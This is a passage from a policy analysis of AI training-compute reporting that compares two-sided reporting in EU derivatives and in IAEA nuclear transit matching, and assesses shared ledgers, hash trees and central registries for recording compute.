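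The saving from a shared hub grows with the number of regulators. If three regulators each collected reports from all 15 developers and 25 cloud providers, there would be 120 reporting connections. One hub that served all three would need 43. But the regulators would have to accept the same report, or at least the same underlying data, and they don't currently agree on what to count.

### Trade secrets and liability

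A compute report can help competitors estimate a model's size. If a competitor learned that the sample run used 3.36 × 10^25 FLOP and correctly guessed that the developer had trained on 14 trillion tokens, it could use the parameter method in reverse to calculate that the model had 400 billion parameters. If it guessed 10 trillion tokens instead, it would get 560 billion, which is still a useful estimate.

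Training plans are probably more sensitive than compute totals, because outsiders can often estimate a model's training compute after its release but can't easily find out what a developer will train next. The quarterly reports would have covered activities planned for the following six months, and the cloud providers' reports would have included the expected end date of each training run.

The cloud proposal would also have required providers to report how the trained model was protected, including any unauthorised access to model parameters or code in the previous four years. A provider would usually have had to ask its customer for this information. Since the largest cloud providers also develop their own models, a developer might have had to describe its security failures to a competitor before the government learned of them.

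ITIF, a technology think tank, argues in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* that foreign customers don't want the US government to know how they use rented computing, and that some would move to providers outside the United States. The Coalition and NetChoice make similar predictions. None of them estimates how many would leave. The argument seems stronger for ordinary cloud services than for large training runs, because few companies can supply thousands of linked advanced chips.

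The law already prevented officials from publishing information from the developers' reports unless the President decided that keeping it secret would harm national defence. The trade groups still wanted the rule to state that the reports were exempt from freedom-of-information requests. SIIA also objected to sending the reports by email. If a company emails an encrypted file and then sends the password in a second email, anyone who breaks into the mailbox has both.

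Legal liability could cost far more than the staff time. Under the cloud proposal, the maximum civil penalty for most violations, including false or missing reports, would have been $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. If the rule had covered the sample run, priced at $2 per accelerator-hour, the provider could have faced a penalty of up to $110 million over a report that was supposed to take 20 minutes to write. A provider facing that risk would probably spend many more hours on legal review.

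### Who bears the cost?

Developers and cloud providers would each pay for their own staff at first, but a provider could pass its costs on to customers. If it spread $11,000 a year over the sample run's 27.5 million accelerator-hours, the price would rise by 0.04 cents per hour. A $1 million set-up cost would add 3.6 cents per hour, or about 2% of a $2 hourly price, if the provider recovered it all from one customer in a single rental.

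Set-up costs would be hardest on small cloud providers, which have fewer customers to spread them across. SIIA also worried about start-ups, but the quarterly reports would have applied only to companies the Bureau described as well-resourced. CCIA warned that cloud providers might stop offering free security services to small businesses and charities to pay for identity checks. If they did, some of the cost would fall on people who have nothing to do with AI training.

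Foreign resellers would have paid for their own identification programmes. The Bureau left those costs out of its total because they would fall outside the United States, so even its high estimate doesn't include everyone's costs. American taxpayers would have paid for the officials who reviewed the reports.

With bilateral reporting, a company would also have to pay for mistakes it didn't make. If a developer lost a week of logs, its cloud provider would still have to search its own records and answer the regulator's questions. A contract could make the company at fault pay for the investigation. Such a term would be harder to apply if the two companies had counted different operations, since neither would have made a mistake.

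## How often do two-sided reports disagree in finance and nuclear safeguards?

Nobody has published a mismatch rate for AI training compute, but regulators in two other fields have long collected two reports of the same event. In European derivatives trading, about 10–12% of records had no matching record from the other party at the end of 2025, down from 30% or more in mid-2024. In nuclear safeguards, the International Atomic Energy Agency's software could match about 95% of reports of domestic transfers in 2016, but only 25% of reports of foreign ones. Many of these failures seem to come from missing reports and inconsistent identifiers. Few of the published figures measure actual disagreement about quantities.

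### How repositories compare two reports of a trade

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the price of oil. Under the European Market Infrastructure Regulation (EMIR), both parties normally have to report each derivative by the end of the next working day. They send their reports to trade repositories, companies that collect the data for regulators. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) supervises the repositories and monitors the data. ESMA's *2025 Report on Quality and Use of Data webinar* (2026) counts 184,000 reporting parties, an average of 35.6 million open positions, and 13.8 billion events such as new trades, changes and terminations.

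Suppose a bank and an airline agree a contract on €10 million of fuel. They give the contract a unique trade identifier, and each includes the identifier in its own report. The bank's repository looks for a report from the airline with the same identifier, and if it has none, it checks with the other repositories. Once it finds the airline's report, it pairs the two reports. The repositories then match them by comparing them field by field. Some fields, such as the currency, have to be identical, while others can differ slightly.

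If the airline mistypes the identifier, both reports stay unpaired even if every other field agrees. If it uses the right identifier but writes €100 million instead of €10 million, the reports pair but don't match. Only the second case would count towards the mismatch rate defined here for compute, which covers only paired records.

### Pairing rates since 2020

ESMA's *EMIR and SFTR data quality report 2020* described the reconciliation rate as improved but still "unsatisfactory", and found that a high percentage of derivatives went unreported. ESMA then stopped publishing pairing rates for a time, according to Cappitech's *ESMA 4th annual data quality report*. Finberg (2025), writing for S&P Global, estimates that fewer than 60% of reports paired before the EU introduced new reporting rules, EMIR Refit, in April 2024.

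The figures since then come from ESMA's *2024 Report on Quality and Use of Data* and *2025 Report on quality and use of data* (2026).

| Share of records with the problem | Mid-2024 | December 2024 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trades not reported by both sides | 33.9% | 20.5% | 10–12% |
| Positions not reported consistently by both sides | 55.2% | 22.2% | 10–12% |
| Unpaired reports | About 30% | Not given | 10–12% |
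| Outdated valuation | About 25% | 16.2% | Below 5% |
| Missing valuation | Not given | 12.6% | About 10% |

The improvement since mid-2024 is partly a recovery from the switch to new rules. Repositories rejected about 20% of records when the rules took effect, compared with an average of 1.4% before. Firms also had 180 days to update 12 million older contracts, about 36% of those open at the time. Finberg's rough estimate that more than 40% of reports were unpaired before the reform is a fairer baseline. If it is right, the share fell by about three quarters in under two years.

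The first three rows mostly show whether both reports exist and can be linked. ESMA's *Data quality dashboard for EMIR REFIT* (2025) defines the first row as the number of open trades that don't have reports from both sides. The share of trades on which both sides agree in every field must therefore be lower than 88–90%, but ESMA's last two annual reports don't give it for EMIR. Missing valuations suggest it could be much lower, since a report without a valuation can't match on that field. ESMA found that matching was still a problem in 2025 in a parallel system for securities lending and similar transactions, even though reconciliation had improved.

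### Did common formats fix the problem?

EMIR Refit required every firm and repository to use the same file format, fields and structure. It also introduced a global product identifier for derivatives that had no existing code. ESMA calls standard formats and methods a key reason for the improvement. This seems plausible, because two firms' reports can't match on a field that each firm writes differently.

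But the improvement sped up in early 2025, most of a year after the new format arrived, while regulators were pressing firms to correct their data. ESMA had given national regulators lists of problems, and 18 regulators contacted 86 firms about 228 reporting issues. A year later, firms had at least halved the number of faulty records for 149 of the 228 issues (65%). No published analysis separates the effect of the format from the effect of the regulators' pressure.

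Fines probably explain little of the improvement. National regulators took only two formal measures over EMIR reporting in 2024, including one fine of €90,000. In 2023 they took seven, with fines totalling €342,705.

A correctly formatted report can still fail to pair with the other side's report. In December 2024, about a fifth of trades did not have reports from both sides, and by February 2025 repositories rejected only 0.0047% of files for technical errors. Format checks catch an empty field or an impossible date, but not a valid identifier that belongs to a different trade.

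Some fields are also poorly suited to matching. For example, firms enter the name of the index behind a derivative as free text, so one side of a trade might write "3-month Euribor" and the other "EURIBOR 3M". ESMA's *Final Report On the Call for Evidence on a comprehensive approach* (2026) proposes leaving this field out of reconciliation. Comparing reports held by different repositories also remained difficult after the reform.

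When the two parties to a trade report different numbers of trades, a regulator can't tell from the data which one is wrong. It has to ask both, and if the parties are in different countries, two national regulators may have to get involved.

### One report or two?

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates most American derivatives, uses one-sided reporting, in which one party to each swap is responsible for reporting it. If a registered dealer trades with an ordinary company, the dealer reports the swap and must regularly check the repository's data against its own books. The company files nothing, but it must tell the dealer if it discovers an error. There are no pairs of reports to reconcile, so there is no American rate to compare with ESMA's. There is also no second report to reveal a trade that the dealer leaves out.

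European firms have pressed for something similar because of the cost. ESMA used a Deloitte survey of 30 organisations to estimate that firms spend €1.0 billion to €4.2 billion a year on EMIR and two overlapping reporting systems. The public authorities that answered a separate survey spend about €19 million a year in total, so firms bear nearly all of the cost. Two-sided reporting was one of the three main causes of firms' costs, and the largest for non-financial companies. Firms said they spend more on finding and correcting mismatches than on sending the reports. ESMA did not estimate how much of the total comes from two-sided reporting.

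In July 2026, ESMA nevertheless rejected a full move to one-sided reporting. It argued that two independent reports let regulators spot gaps and inconsistencies, and that a single report would not reliably describe both sides of a trade. It proposed that financial firms report for both sides when they trade with non-financial companies, as already happens with smaller non-financial companies. Non-financial companies make up about 55% of reporting parties but take part in fewer than 10% of trades, so the change would relieve many companies while affecting relatively little of the data.

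For other trades, ESMA wants a later change to EU law that would make the "most sophisticated counterparty" report for both sides. Technical rules would set out the exceptions and details. Repositories would stop reconciling reports where one firm files for both. ESMA also wants to merge the three reporting systems into one, but expects this no earlier than the second half of 2031, even if lawmakers act quickly. It predicts that the merger would cut firms' running costs by 22–24%, though most of that saving can't be attributed to ending two-sided reporting.

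If a bank writes both reports, they will nearly always agree, even when both are wrong. The mismatch rate would fall without the data getting any better. ESMA accepts that firms would need stronger internal controls, and it would keep a separate EMIR duty for the parties to compare their portfolios. Firms would still make that comparison to manage their own risks, but regulators would no longer have independent reports to compare routinely.

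The cost argument seems weaker for AI compute. Both parties to a derivative know its main terms, so the second report largely repeats the first. But a cloud provider's record of machines and hours contains different information from a developer's estimate of FLOP, and the regulator would lose the provider's record if the developer reported for both.

### Matching shipments of nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons, partly by comparing reports of material leaving one site with reports of material arriving at another. Countries with comprehensive safeguards agreements have to declare these transfers by set deadlines, while nuclear-weapon states do so voluntarily, according to *Transit Matching for International Safeguards* (2014).

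The shipping site measures the nuclear material, gives the batch a name, and records how much it contains. The receiving site records the batch's arrival and measures it again. Each site's national or regional authority then reports the change in the site's stock to the IAEA. The IAEA's software searches for the shipment that matches each receipt, and analysts try to match the remaining reports by hand.

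According to *Best Practices for NPT Transit Matching* (Gilligan, Snow and colleagues, 2016), the IAEA received reports of about 900,000 transactions a year, about 500,000 of them transfers. Matching software paired about 95% of the domestic transfers and 25% of the foreign ones. Even if all 500,000 had been domestic, analysts would have had about 25,000 unmatched transfers to deal with, or about 60,000 if a tenth had been foreign.

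The IAEA doesn't appear to publish the share of reports that remain unmatched after this manual work. Gilligan and colleagues suggested including such statistics in its annual safeguards report, and warned against leaving cases open for years or even decades. The 25% figure therefore measures how well software can link reports, and gives almost no information about how much material is missing.

Batches are a common source of mismatches because the receiving site may divide, combine or rename them. *Transit Matching Blockchain Prototype* (Frazar, Joslyn and colleagues, 2019) describes a trial ledger for these reports that had to allow for one shipment arriving as several batches and several shipments arriving as one. Voluntary reporting causes other mismatches, because a nuclear-weapon state may report an export that the receiving country doesn't report, or leave out details that the software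 needs.

Some disagreements have more mundane causes. At a 2016 workshop, officials worked through a fictional case in which a country had sent material to a site listed under a closed facility's code. In another exercise, a ship broke down and returned to port after the country had already reported the export. Both reports would need correcting, but neither would mean that material had been stolen.

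Costantini (1990), in *The Application of Expert System Techniques to International Transit Matching*, attributed much of the manual work in transit matching to differences in national reporting practice. Gilligan and colleagues were still recommending common codes and clearer definitions 26 years later, and concluded that inaccurate reports caused more delay than late ones.

The same software handles both kinds of transfer, so the gap between 95% and 25% suggests that common rules matter a lot. Within one country, a single authority can collect both reports and require the same codes, whereas a transfer across a border requires two authorities to agree. Compute reports could have the same problem when a developer rents a cluster abroad.

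### Testing a difference against measurement error

Gilligan and colleagues advise the receiving site to report the quantity and batch name that the shipper declared, then submit any correction separately. This makes the two reports easier to link, but agreement between them then shows only that the batch arrived. The receiver must measure the material itself to check the quantity. The IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* lists the difference between the two sites' figures, called the shipper/receiver difference, among the basic concepts of nuclear accounting.

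No two measurements agree exactly, so the size of the difference has to be compared with the error expected from the instruments. If the shipper measures S and the receiver measures R, and their errors are independent, the difference D and its standard error are:

D = S − R

σ_D = √(σ_S² + σ_R²)

Here σ_S and σ_R are the standard errors of the shipper's and receiver's measurements, or how far each typically falls from the true value. In an invented example, the shipper measures 1,000.0 kg of uranium with a standard error of 0.5 kg, and the receiver measures 998.2 kg with a standard error of 0.6 kg. The difference of 1.8 kg has a standard error of about 0.78 kg, so it equals about 2.3 standard errors.

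That would trigger an investigation under a limit of two standard errors but not under a limit of three. A lower limit catches smaller losses but produces more false alarms. If errors are normally distributed, honest measurements differ by more than two standard errors about 5% of the time and by more than three about 0.3% of the time.

Small differences can also add up. If 100 such shipments each arrive 0.5 kg short, none will stand out, but the total shortfall will be 50 kg. The standard error of the total is about 7.8 kg, because random errors partly cancel out. The shortfall is therefore more than six standard errors, which would point to a badly calibrated scale or to someone removing material.

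Inspectors can also take their own measurements. Nardi, who ran the IAEA's data-processing services, wrote in 1986 that inspections usually take place at the shipping and receiving facilities. The IAEA therefore doesn't have to rely entirely on either party's figure.

### Applying this to AI compute

Reports on compute would need a common identifier. The cloud provider could number each rental, and the developer could number each training run. The developer would list how many accelerator-hours of each rental went to each run and how many went to other work. A single number for each run would not be enough, because one rental can contain several runs and one run can use several rentals, much as nuclear shipments can be divided or combined.

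Names may not stay the same each time a nuclear batch or compute rental changes hands. Whitaker, Gilligan and Oakberg (2015), in *Correlating Container IDs with Batch Names to Increase the Efficiency and Timeliness*, looked at linking the names of nuclear batches to the containers that hold them. For compute, the closest equivalent to container IDs would be the chips' serial numbers, which the provider could attach to each rental. The serial numbers would stay the same even if a reseller renamed the rental.

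The two companies would also need to agree on units and a tolerance, and the nuclear test shows why they should compare accelerator-hours before FLOP. If each can count hours with a standard error of 0.5%, a limit of two standard errors would allow a difference of about 390,000 hours for the sample run. That is roughly one day's use of the whole cluster, so a missing week would be obvious.

FLOP estimates would give a much weaker test than hours would. Suppose, for illustration, that the developer's estimate has a standard error of 10% and the cloud provider's has one of 20%. The developer could then report 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP and the provider 3.4 × 10^25, and the reports would still just pass. Hours will almost certainly be easier to agree on, because both companies already need them for billing.

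A regulator would also have to require the companies to resolve differences. The IAEA sends countries regular lists of unmatched transfers, and Gilligan and colleagues recommend a permanent contact address so that queries don't get lost when staff change. For compute, the rule could set a deadline for explaining a difference and require the companies to keep their logs until the case is closed. It would have to apply to both companies, since the regulator often won't know which one made the mistake.

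The regulator should let the two companies copy identifiers and dates from each other, as nuclear sites do with batch names, but not the figures used to check one report against the other.

### Where the comparison fails

Compute reporting would involve far fewer records than derivatives reporting. If 15 developers each rented from three cloud providers and reported every quarter, a regulator would compare 180 pairs of reports a year. If 11% of the pairs failed to match, roughly the share of EMIR reports that were unpaired at the end of 2025, about 20 would need attention. People could investigate all of them, so automatic matching would save much less work than it does for millions of derivatives. In the earlier cost model, an 11% mismatch rate would bring the yearly total for one developer and one provider to about 470 hours.

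Such a small system would also produce less reliable statistics. If one developer and one provider disagreed every quarter, that pair alone would add 2.2 percentage points to the mismatch rate. It could take years to collect enough reports to distinguish a consistent bias from ordinary error.

Incentives also differ between derivatives trading and cloud computing. When a derivative gains value for one party, it loses value for the other, so at least one of them usually has a reason to correct a wrong valuation. A cloud provider bills the developer for hours used, regardless of the FLOP figure the developer reports, so it has a financial reason to get the hours right but little reason to contradict a good customer about training compute.

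The most important difference from nuclear safeguards is that training compute can't be measured after it has been used. An inspector can measure uranium again after delivery, so a stocktake should eventually reveal a missing kilogram. Once a rental ends, the chips look the same whether they ran at 20% utilisation or 60%. The regulator can count the parameters in the finished model, but it can't tell from them how many tokens the developer used in training. To find that out, it needs records made while the chips were running.

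## How would a shared ledger for compute use work?

A shared ledger is one record that several organisations can write to and read, built so that nobody can change past entries unnoticed. For AI compute, the cloud provider would enter accelerator-hours, the developer would enter its training runs and operation counts, and software would compare the two. No published proposal or product appears to connect developers, cloud providers and regulators in this way, so the ledger for the sample run below is an illustration that combines parts of existing systems. Most of the benefits of a shared ledger probably don't require several operators, since one body could run it and outsiders could check that old entries hadn't been altered.

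### Signatures and commitments

Each entry is a short file, for example one stating that a developer rented 16,384 chips for 70 days. The company that writes the entry signs it digitally with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this file. *Blockchain Technology Overview* (Yaga, Mell and colleagues, 2018), a guide from the US standards agency NIST, points out that a signature links an entry to a key but doesn't identify which company holds that key. A regulator would have to check that separately.

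The other basic tool is a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a fingerprint of fixed length. The widely used SHA-256 produces 64 characters. Changing one digit of the file gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly find two files that have the same fingerprint.

A company can put the file's fingerprint on the ledger and keep the file itself private. The fingerprint is a commitment because it fixes the file's contents without revealing them. If the regulator later asks for the file and the company hands over a different one, its fingerprint won't match the one on the ledger.

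However, a compute figure would be easy to work out from a plain fingerprint. If a developer rounds its figure to two digits, there are only 360 possible figures between 10^23 and 10^27 FLOP, and a competitor who knew the rest of the entry could try them all in under a second. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random number to the file before hashing it, and giving that number only to people who are allowed to read the file.

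### The hash tree

The operator can protect the whole record by combining the fingerprints into a hash tree. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) uses a seven-entry example to describe how this works in public logs of web certificates, the files that let a browser confirm it has reached a genuine website.

The operator first hashes each entry to get its fingerprint. If there are seven entries, it joins the fingerprints of entries 1 and 2 and hashes the result, does the same for 3 and 4 and for 5 and 6, and leaves 7 on its own. It then joins and hashes these four fingerprints in pairs, and does the same with the remaining two to get a single fingerprint, called the root. Changing a digit in any entry changes the root. The operator signs and publishes the root at regular intervals.

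A reader can check one entry without the whole record. To check entry 4, the reader needs only the fingerprint of entry 3, the joint fingerprint of entries 1 and 2, and the joint fingerprint of entries 5 to 7. Combining these with the fingerprint of entry 4 should give the published root. With a million entries, the reader would need about 20 fingerprints.

The operator can also prove that it has only added entries. Suppose a reader saved the root when the record had four entries. The new root for seven entries combines the old root with a single fingerprint of entries 5 to 7. The operator supplies that fingerprint, and the reader repeats the calculation. If the result matches the new root, the first four entries haven't changed.

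These checks depend on readers saving old roots and comparing them. Laurie and colleagues warn that an operator could show different versions of the record to different readers, so readers still have to treat the operator as a trusted third party. On a compute ledger, the developer, the cloud provider and the regulator could detect this by sending each other the latest root they have received.

### Who writes, reads and operates

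A blockchain is a ledger that groups entries into blocks, each containing a fingerprint of the previous block. Anyone can read Bitcoin's blockchain and add to it. Yaga and colleagues contrast such open networks with permissioned ones, where only approved organisations can publish blocks. A compute ledger would almost certainly be permissioned. The cloud provider could add entries only about the machines it supplied, and the developer only about its own training runs.

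Some permissioned ledgers show an entry's contents only to the companies involved, while everyone else sees only that the entry exists. Competitors who saw that a developer and a cloud provider had just signed an entry might still guess that a large training run was starting. To prevent this, the ledger could hide the companies' names or show outsiders only the roots.

Companies correct mistakes by adding a new entry that refers to the original. The original stays on the ledger, so the regulator can see when a company changed its figure.

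If several organisations operate the ledger, each keeps a copy, and they need a rule for agreeing on each update. Anyone can join Bitcoin anonymously, so its operators compete to add updates by using large amounts of electricity. Operators that know each other can vote instead. Suppose a compute ledger has four operators and each update needs three signatures. Two conflicting updates would need six signatures, so at least two operators would have to sign both, and one dishonest operator couldn't create a second version alone.

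Three operators acting together could still rewrite the record. Yaga and colleagues note that the group in charge of a permissioned blockchain can replace any number of past blocks. Someone who had saved an old root would notice the change but couldn't prevent it.

### The sample run on the ledger

For the sample run, the ledger could hold seven entries.

| Entry | Writer | Contents |
|---|---|---|
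| 1. Rental opened | Cloud provider, with the developer's signature | Rental number, start date, type and serial numbers of 16,384 chips |
| 2. Run declared | Developer | Run number, rental it will use, planned FLOP |
| 3. Hours supplied | Cloud provider | 27.5 million accelerator-hours; 60 days of readings that look like training |
| 4. Hours used | Developer | 23.6 million for the run, 3.9 million for other work |
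| 5. Operation count | Developer | 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP and the counting rules behind it |
| 6. Comparison | Ledger software | Hours and operations within tolerance |
| 7. Agreement | Both companies | Signatures on entries 3 to 6 |

The readings in entry 3 would come from the power and traffic data that, as Heim and colleagues found, cloud providers largely have already.

The software first compares the hours in entries 3 and 4. It could allow a difference of about 390,000 hours, or one day's use of the whole cluster. It then divides the operation count by the number of operations the chips could have done at peak speed in the 23.6 million hours of training. That gives a utilisation of 40%, within the usual range of 20% to 60%, so both checks pass.

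If the developer had lost a week of logs, its entries would have totaled about 24.8 million hours, and the software would have opened a query. The rules might give both companies 14 days to explain the difference. If the developer found the missing hours in another system, it would add a correcting entry, and the software would run the comparison again.

A false report of 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP would fail the second check, because it implies a utilisation of about 11%. The developer could avoid this by assigning only 6.9 million hours to the run and 20.6 million to other work, which would raise the implied utilisation to 36%. But 6.9 million hours is about 18 days on the whole cluster, while the cloud provider's entry shows 60 days of apparent training. The software could flag the contradiction, but a person would have to find out what the developer did in the other 42 days.

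The software needs the actual figures for these checks. It can't compare commitments, because the fingerprints of two nearly equal numbers look nothing alike. The companies could exchange figures privately, run the same program on their own machines, and put only commitments and the signed result on the ledger. If a developer doesn't want to show its operation count to a cloud provider that also competes with it, the regulator could run the second check.

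The regulator would normally see only the run number, the operation count and the result of the comparison. If a query remained unresolved, or the operation count was close to a legal threshold, the regulator could demand the full records and check them against the commitments. The companies would have to keep those records, because a lost file can't be recovered from its commitment.

### Paying from the same entry

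Settlement is the step at which two parties make a transaction final and pay what they owe. At the illustrative price of $2 per accelerator-hour, the developer owes about $55 million for the rental. A smart contract, a program stored on the ledger that runs when set conditions are met, could order the payment once both companies had signed the hours in entry 3. For reserved capacity, the program would also need the terms of the rental contract.

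Payment should depend only on the hours. If it also required agreement on the operation count, a dispute about recomputation could delay the whole $55 million.

*A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) proposes a market for inference in which delayed payments discourage cheating. Machine owners wait several days to be paid and lose the money if a random audit shows that they faked the work. Lin and Zhang calculate that if the wait is seven days and audits catch 90% of cheating, rerunning about one job per machine every three days would be enough to deter it.

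Delayed payment is a poor fit for compute reporting. The cloud provider would have to wait for its money, but the developer has more reason to report a false operation count, and paying later costs the developer nothing.

A bill can also be correct for payment without establishing training compute. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* that existing billing units measure the capacity on a chip's datasheet, which can differ a lot from what the chip delivers. One unit they discuss, from the Chinese company DataCanvas, equals 312 trillion operations per second for one hour. If a cloud provider converted the sample rental into this unit using the chips' peak speed, the bill would come to 88 million units, or 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP. This is the same ceiling that the accelerator-hours gave. It would not change even if the chips had sat idle, so it does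 not measure the work done.

Li and colleagues would also reject any bill that exceeds what the machines could supply. Their test site could supply at most 42,840 of their units in a 30-day month, and it billed 33,000. A compute ledger could apply the same rule by rejecting any entry above 27.5 million hours for the sample rental. This would catch overbilling, but it wouldn't show how many of the hours went into one model or which operations count under the law.

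### Three ways to run the record

A ledger with several operators is one option. Another is a central registry, where all parties report to a single trusted body that keeps the record. A third design copies the web certificate logs, in which one body runs the record but publishes signed roots so that outsiders can check it.

| Design | Likely running cost | Who can see the data | What users have to trust |
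|---|---|---|---|
| Ledger with several operators | Highest, since each operator keeps a copy and all must agree on rules and software | Every operator, unless companies encrypt entries or use commitments | That most operators won't collude |
| Central registry | One database and its staff | The body that runs it | That this body won't leak, lose or alter records |
| Auditable log | One server, plus readers who check it | The operator and approved readers; others see roots | That the operator will accept entries and stay online |

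The web certificate logs provide some real cost figures. Valsorda, whose firm runs one on a single server, puts its cost at $10,000 a year, including hardware, data centre space and network traffic. Older logs seem to have cost much more. MerkleMap's *Static Certificate Transparency* quotes Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that issues web certificates, as saying its older logs cost "approaching seven figures" a year. MerkleMap disputes this and argues that the database should have cost at most $100,000 to $200,000. Aas's *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (2025) announced that Let's Encrypt would shut the older logs down in February 2026. Let's Encrypt's *Reflections on a Year of Sunlight* (2025) says the replacement design can run huge logs with "comparatively modest resources".

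With 180 pairs of reports a year and seven two-kilobyte entries for each pair, a compute ledger would gain 1,260 entries, or about 2.5 megabytes, a year, while Let's Encrypt's logs grow by 14 to 20 terabytes. Computers and storage would therefore cost very little under any of the three designs. The designs' costs would differ mostly in staff time, because several operators have to agree on rules, update their software together and deal with each other's failures. Using a public blockchain would add a fee for each entry, and *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (2025) notes that such fees are often unpredictable.

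Adding operators to a shared ledger creates more places from which data could leak. Amazon, Google and Microsoft would be well equipped to run the ledger, but they compete with developers whose records it would hold. A central registry keeps the data in one place, so a single break-in could expose all of it. If an auditable log held only cryptographic commitments to the records, a break-in would expose much less.

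Baskaran, Pherwani and Krishnan (2026), in *Aegon*, propose an auditable log for a different purpose, recording AI companies' licences to use web content. One broker keeps the entries in an ordinary database and maintains a hash tree over them. They argue that this is as easy to verify as a blockchain and avoids the overhead of reaching agreement among operators. Their claim seems slightly too strong, since a single operator can refuse an entry or go offline. They accept that users have to trust the broker, and that the log can't reveal an event that a company never recorded. Adding more operators wouldn't reveal those events either.

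Web certificate logs work partly because browsers can refuse a certificate that lacks a receipt from a log. A regulator could similarly refuse a compute report that lacks a receipt. Anyone can also read the certificate logs, so website owners can watch for certificates they didn't request. But far fewer people would check a confidential compute log.

### When are several operators needed?

*Do you need a Blockchain?* (Wüst and Gervais, 2017) offers a test for whether a blockchain suits a given use. According to Gerard's (2018) summary, also titled *Do you need a Blockchain?*, the parties need one only if they have data to store, more than one of them writes it, and no trusted third party is always online to keep the record. Compute reporting clearly involves data and several writers, so the answer depends on whether the parties have someone they all trust.

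Within one country, or within the EU, the regulator is the obvious choice to run the ledger. Companies would have to send it their reports anyway, and it has little reason to falsify them. A company that worried about the regulator losing or changing its filing could ask for signed receipts and a hash tree, which would turn the registry into an auditable log.

The case for several operators is much stronger when the parties are rival governments. If the United States and China agreed to limit training runs, neither would likely accept a record that the other could rewrite. They would know who all the writers were but wouldn't trust them all, and the public wouldn't need access. The test therefore points to a private, permissioned blockchain.

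Friendly governments could probably use a simpler system. American and European regulators could each run a log and exchange roots, and a developer could send the same signed entries to both. If the developer gave the two regulators different figures under the same counting rules, it would have signed contradictory statements.

Yaga and colleagues list other signs that a blockchain may be suitable, including the need to reduce manual reconciliation and to let regulators monitor activity in real time. Compute reporting might have both needs, but a central database with a common format could also meet them. Gerard, a critic of blockchains, thinks even Wüst and Gervais's test is too favourable to the technology.

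### Proposals for recording AI compute

Several AI policy proposals would use a central registry. Asterisk's *How We Can Regulate AI* suggests that anyone with a large number of chips register training runs in advance, and that the developer, the data centre or both could do so. *AI Model Registries* (2024) proposes national registries that record an advanced model's size, training compute and data. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that data-centre operators keep a register of the workloads they run.

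Other proposals check whether reported workloads account for all of a data centre's chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes giving each workload a certificate that can include its GPU-hours. If an inspector knows the number of chips, the operator must disclose every certificate to account for all of them. For the sample cluster, the certificates would have to total 27.5 million accelerator-hours.

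*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a similar check that the FLOP of all workloads add up to the data centre's capacity. This check would need to adjust for utilisation, whereas counting hours would not. In these schemes, a developer or data-centre operator accounts for its own chips to an inspector, while the illustrative ledger compares separate entries from two companies.

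*Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes a ledger for the training process. At each step or checkpoint, the developer records which documents the model trained on, its test results and a commitment to its updated parameters. An auditor with access to the documents could use these entries to count training tokens, which the finished model doesn't reveal. The paper says that its checks don't verify that the training was carried out correctly.

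### Existing products and markets

Some of the parts for a shared ledger are already on sale. According to *NovaFabric* (2026), Amazon's CloudTrail service logs customers' commands and can sign fingerprints of those logs. The logs could support the ledger's entries on when a rental started and ended, though they don't cover the content of AI work.

EQTY Lab's Verifiable Compute service comes closer to a ledger of AI computation. Intel and Nvidia chips produce attestations, which are statements signed by the hardware about what it is or what it ran. Hedera, a public ledger, then records these statements with a time stamp. EQTY Lab says SCAN, a company that rents out AI chips, was the first infrastructure provider to deploy the service on Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

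*Verifiable Compute & Building Trust in Agentic Supply Chains*, a talk about the service, shows a record of which chips did a job and where, without details of the model or data. The speaker puts the cost at 10% of the computing, which would be about $5.5 million for the sample run. That is more than a hundred times the US government's estimate of a developer's annual spending on quarterly reports. These are the sellers' own accounts, and the record they describe is closer to the rental entry in the illustration than to the operation count.

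Blockchains already settle payments for rented computing. *SoK* (Lui, Sun and colleagues, 2024) lists eleven such markets, including Akash, io.net, Render and Gensyn. *A Survey of Decentralized Physical Infrastructure Network, Research Directions, and Open Challenges* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the wider family of systems in which people earn digital tokens for contributing hardware. In the compute markets, owners offer chips and receive payment through the ledger. Some markets also record owners' reputations or take deposits that owners can lose. These records help to match, pay and discipline suppliers, but a regulator would still have to work out which jobs belonged to which model.

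Lin and Zhang describe a live inference network, BeeNet, that issues no token. Both sides sign a receipt for each job that contains only fingerprints. All 32 requests that Lin and Zhang sent to the network succeeded, but they couldn't verify how it works internally. Their own design would add a shared ledger only where it made payments easier to enforce.

The best-documented false entries come from io.net. The Block's *Solana-based DePIN io.net CEO claims network was attacked in detailed postmortem* reported in April 2024 that, according to the company's chief executive, about 1.8 million fake chips had tried to join the network to collect rewards. Protos' *Solana project CEO says ‘sybil attackers’ gamed metric hoping for airdrop* adds that the network had recently reported more than half a million machines. The company at first identified 120,000 of these as verified, but that figure also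 came into question. ABMedia's *io.net回應攻擊事件* (2024) reports that active connections fell from 600,000 to 10,000 after a security update, partly because genuine owners hadn't yet restarted their machines, so the drop doesn't show how many of the chips were fake.

People exaggerated their hardware on io.net because they earned rewards for supplying it. A developer close to a compute threshold would instead want to report less than it used, or nothing. Although a market can test a chip that someone claims to own, a regulator can't query a training run that neither the developer nor the cloud provider has entered in the ledger.

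## Have shared ledgers cut costs where they were tried?

Nobody appears to have published a measured cost saving from a shared ledger that a central system couldn't also have delivered. Companies and regulators have tried shared ledgers in share trading, bank lending, shipping, phone roaming and nuclear accounting. Several closed or never got past testing, but one for short-term loans handles more than $360 billion a day. For AI compute, halving developers' reporting costs would save about $0.3–0.4 million a year based on the official estimate, probably too little to pay for any shared system. If reporting cost about twice that estimate, a shared system could pay for itself, but a central registry would probably still be cheaper than a ledger with several operators.

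### Replacing an operator that users already trusted

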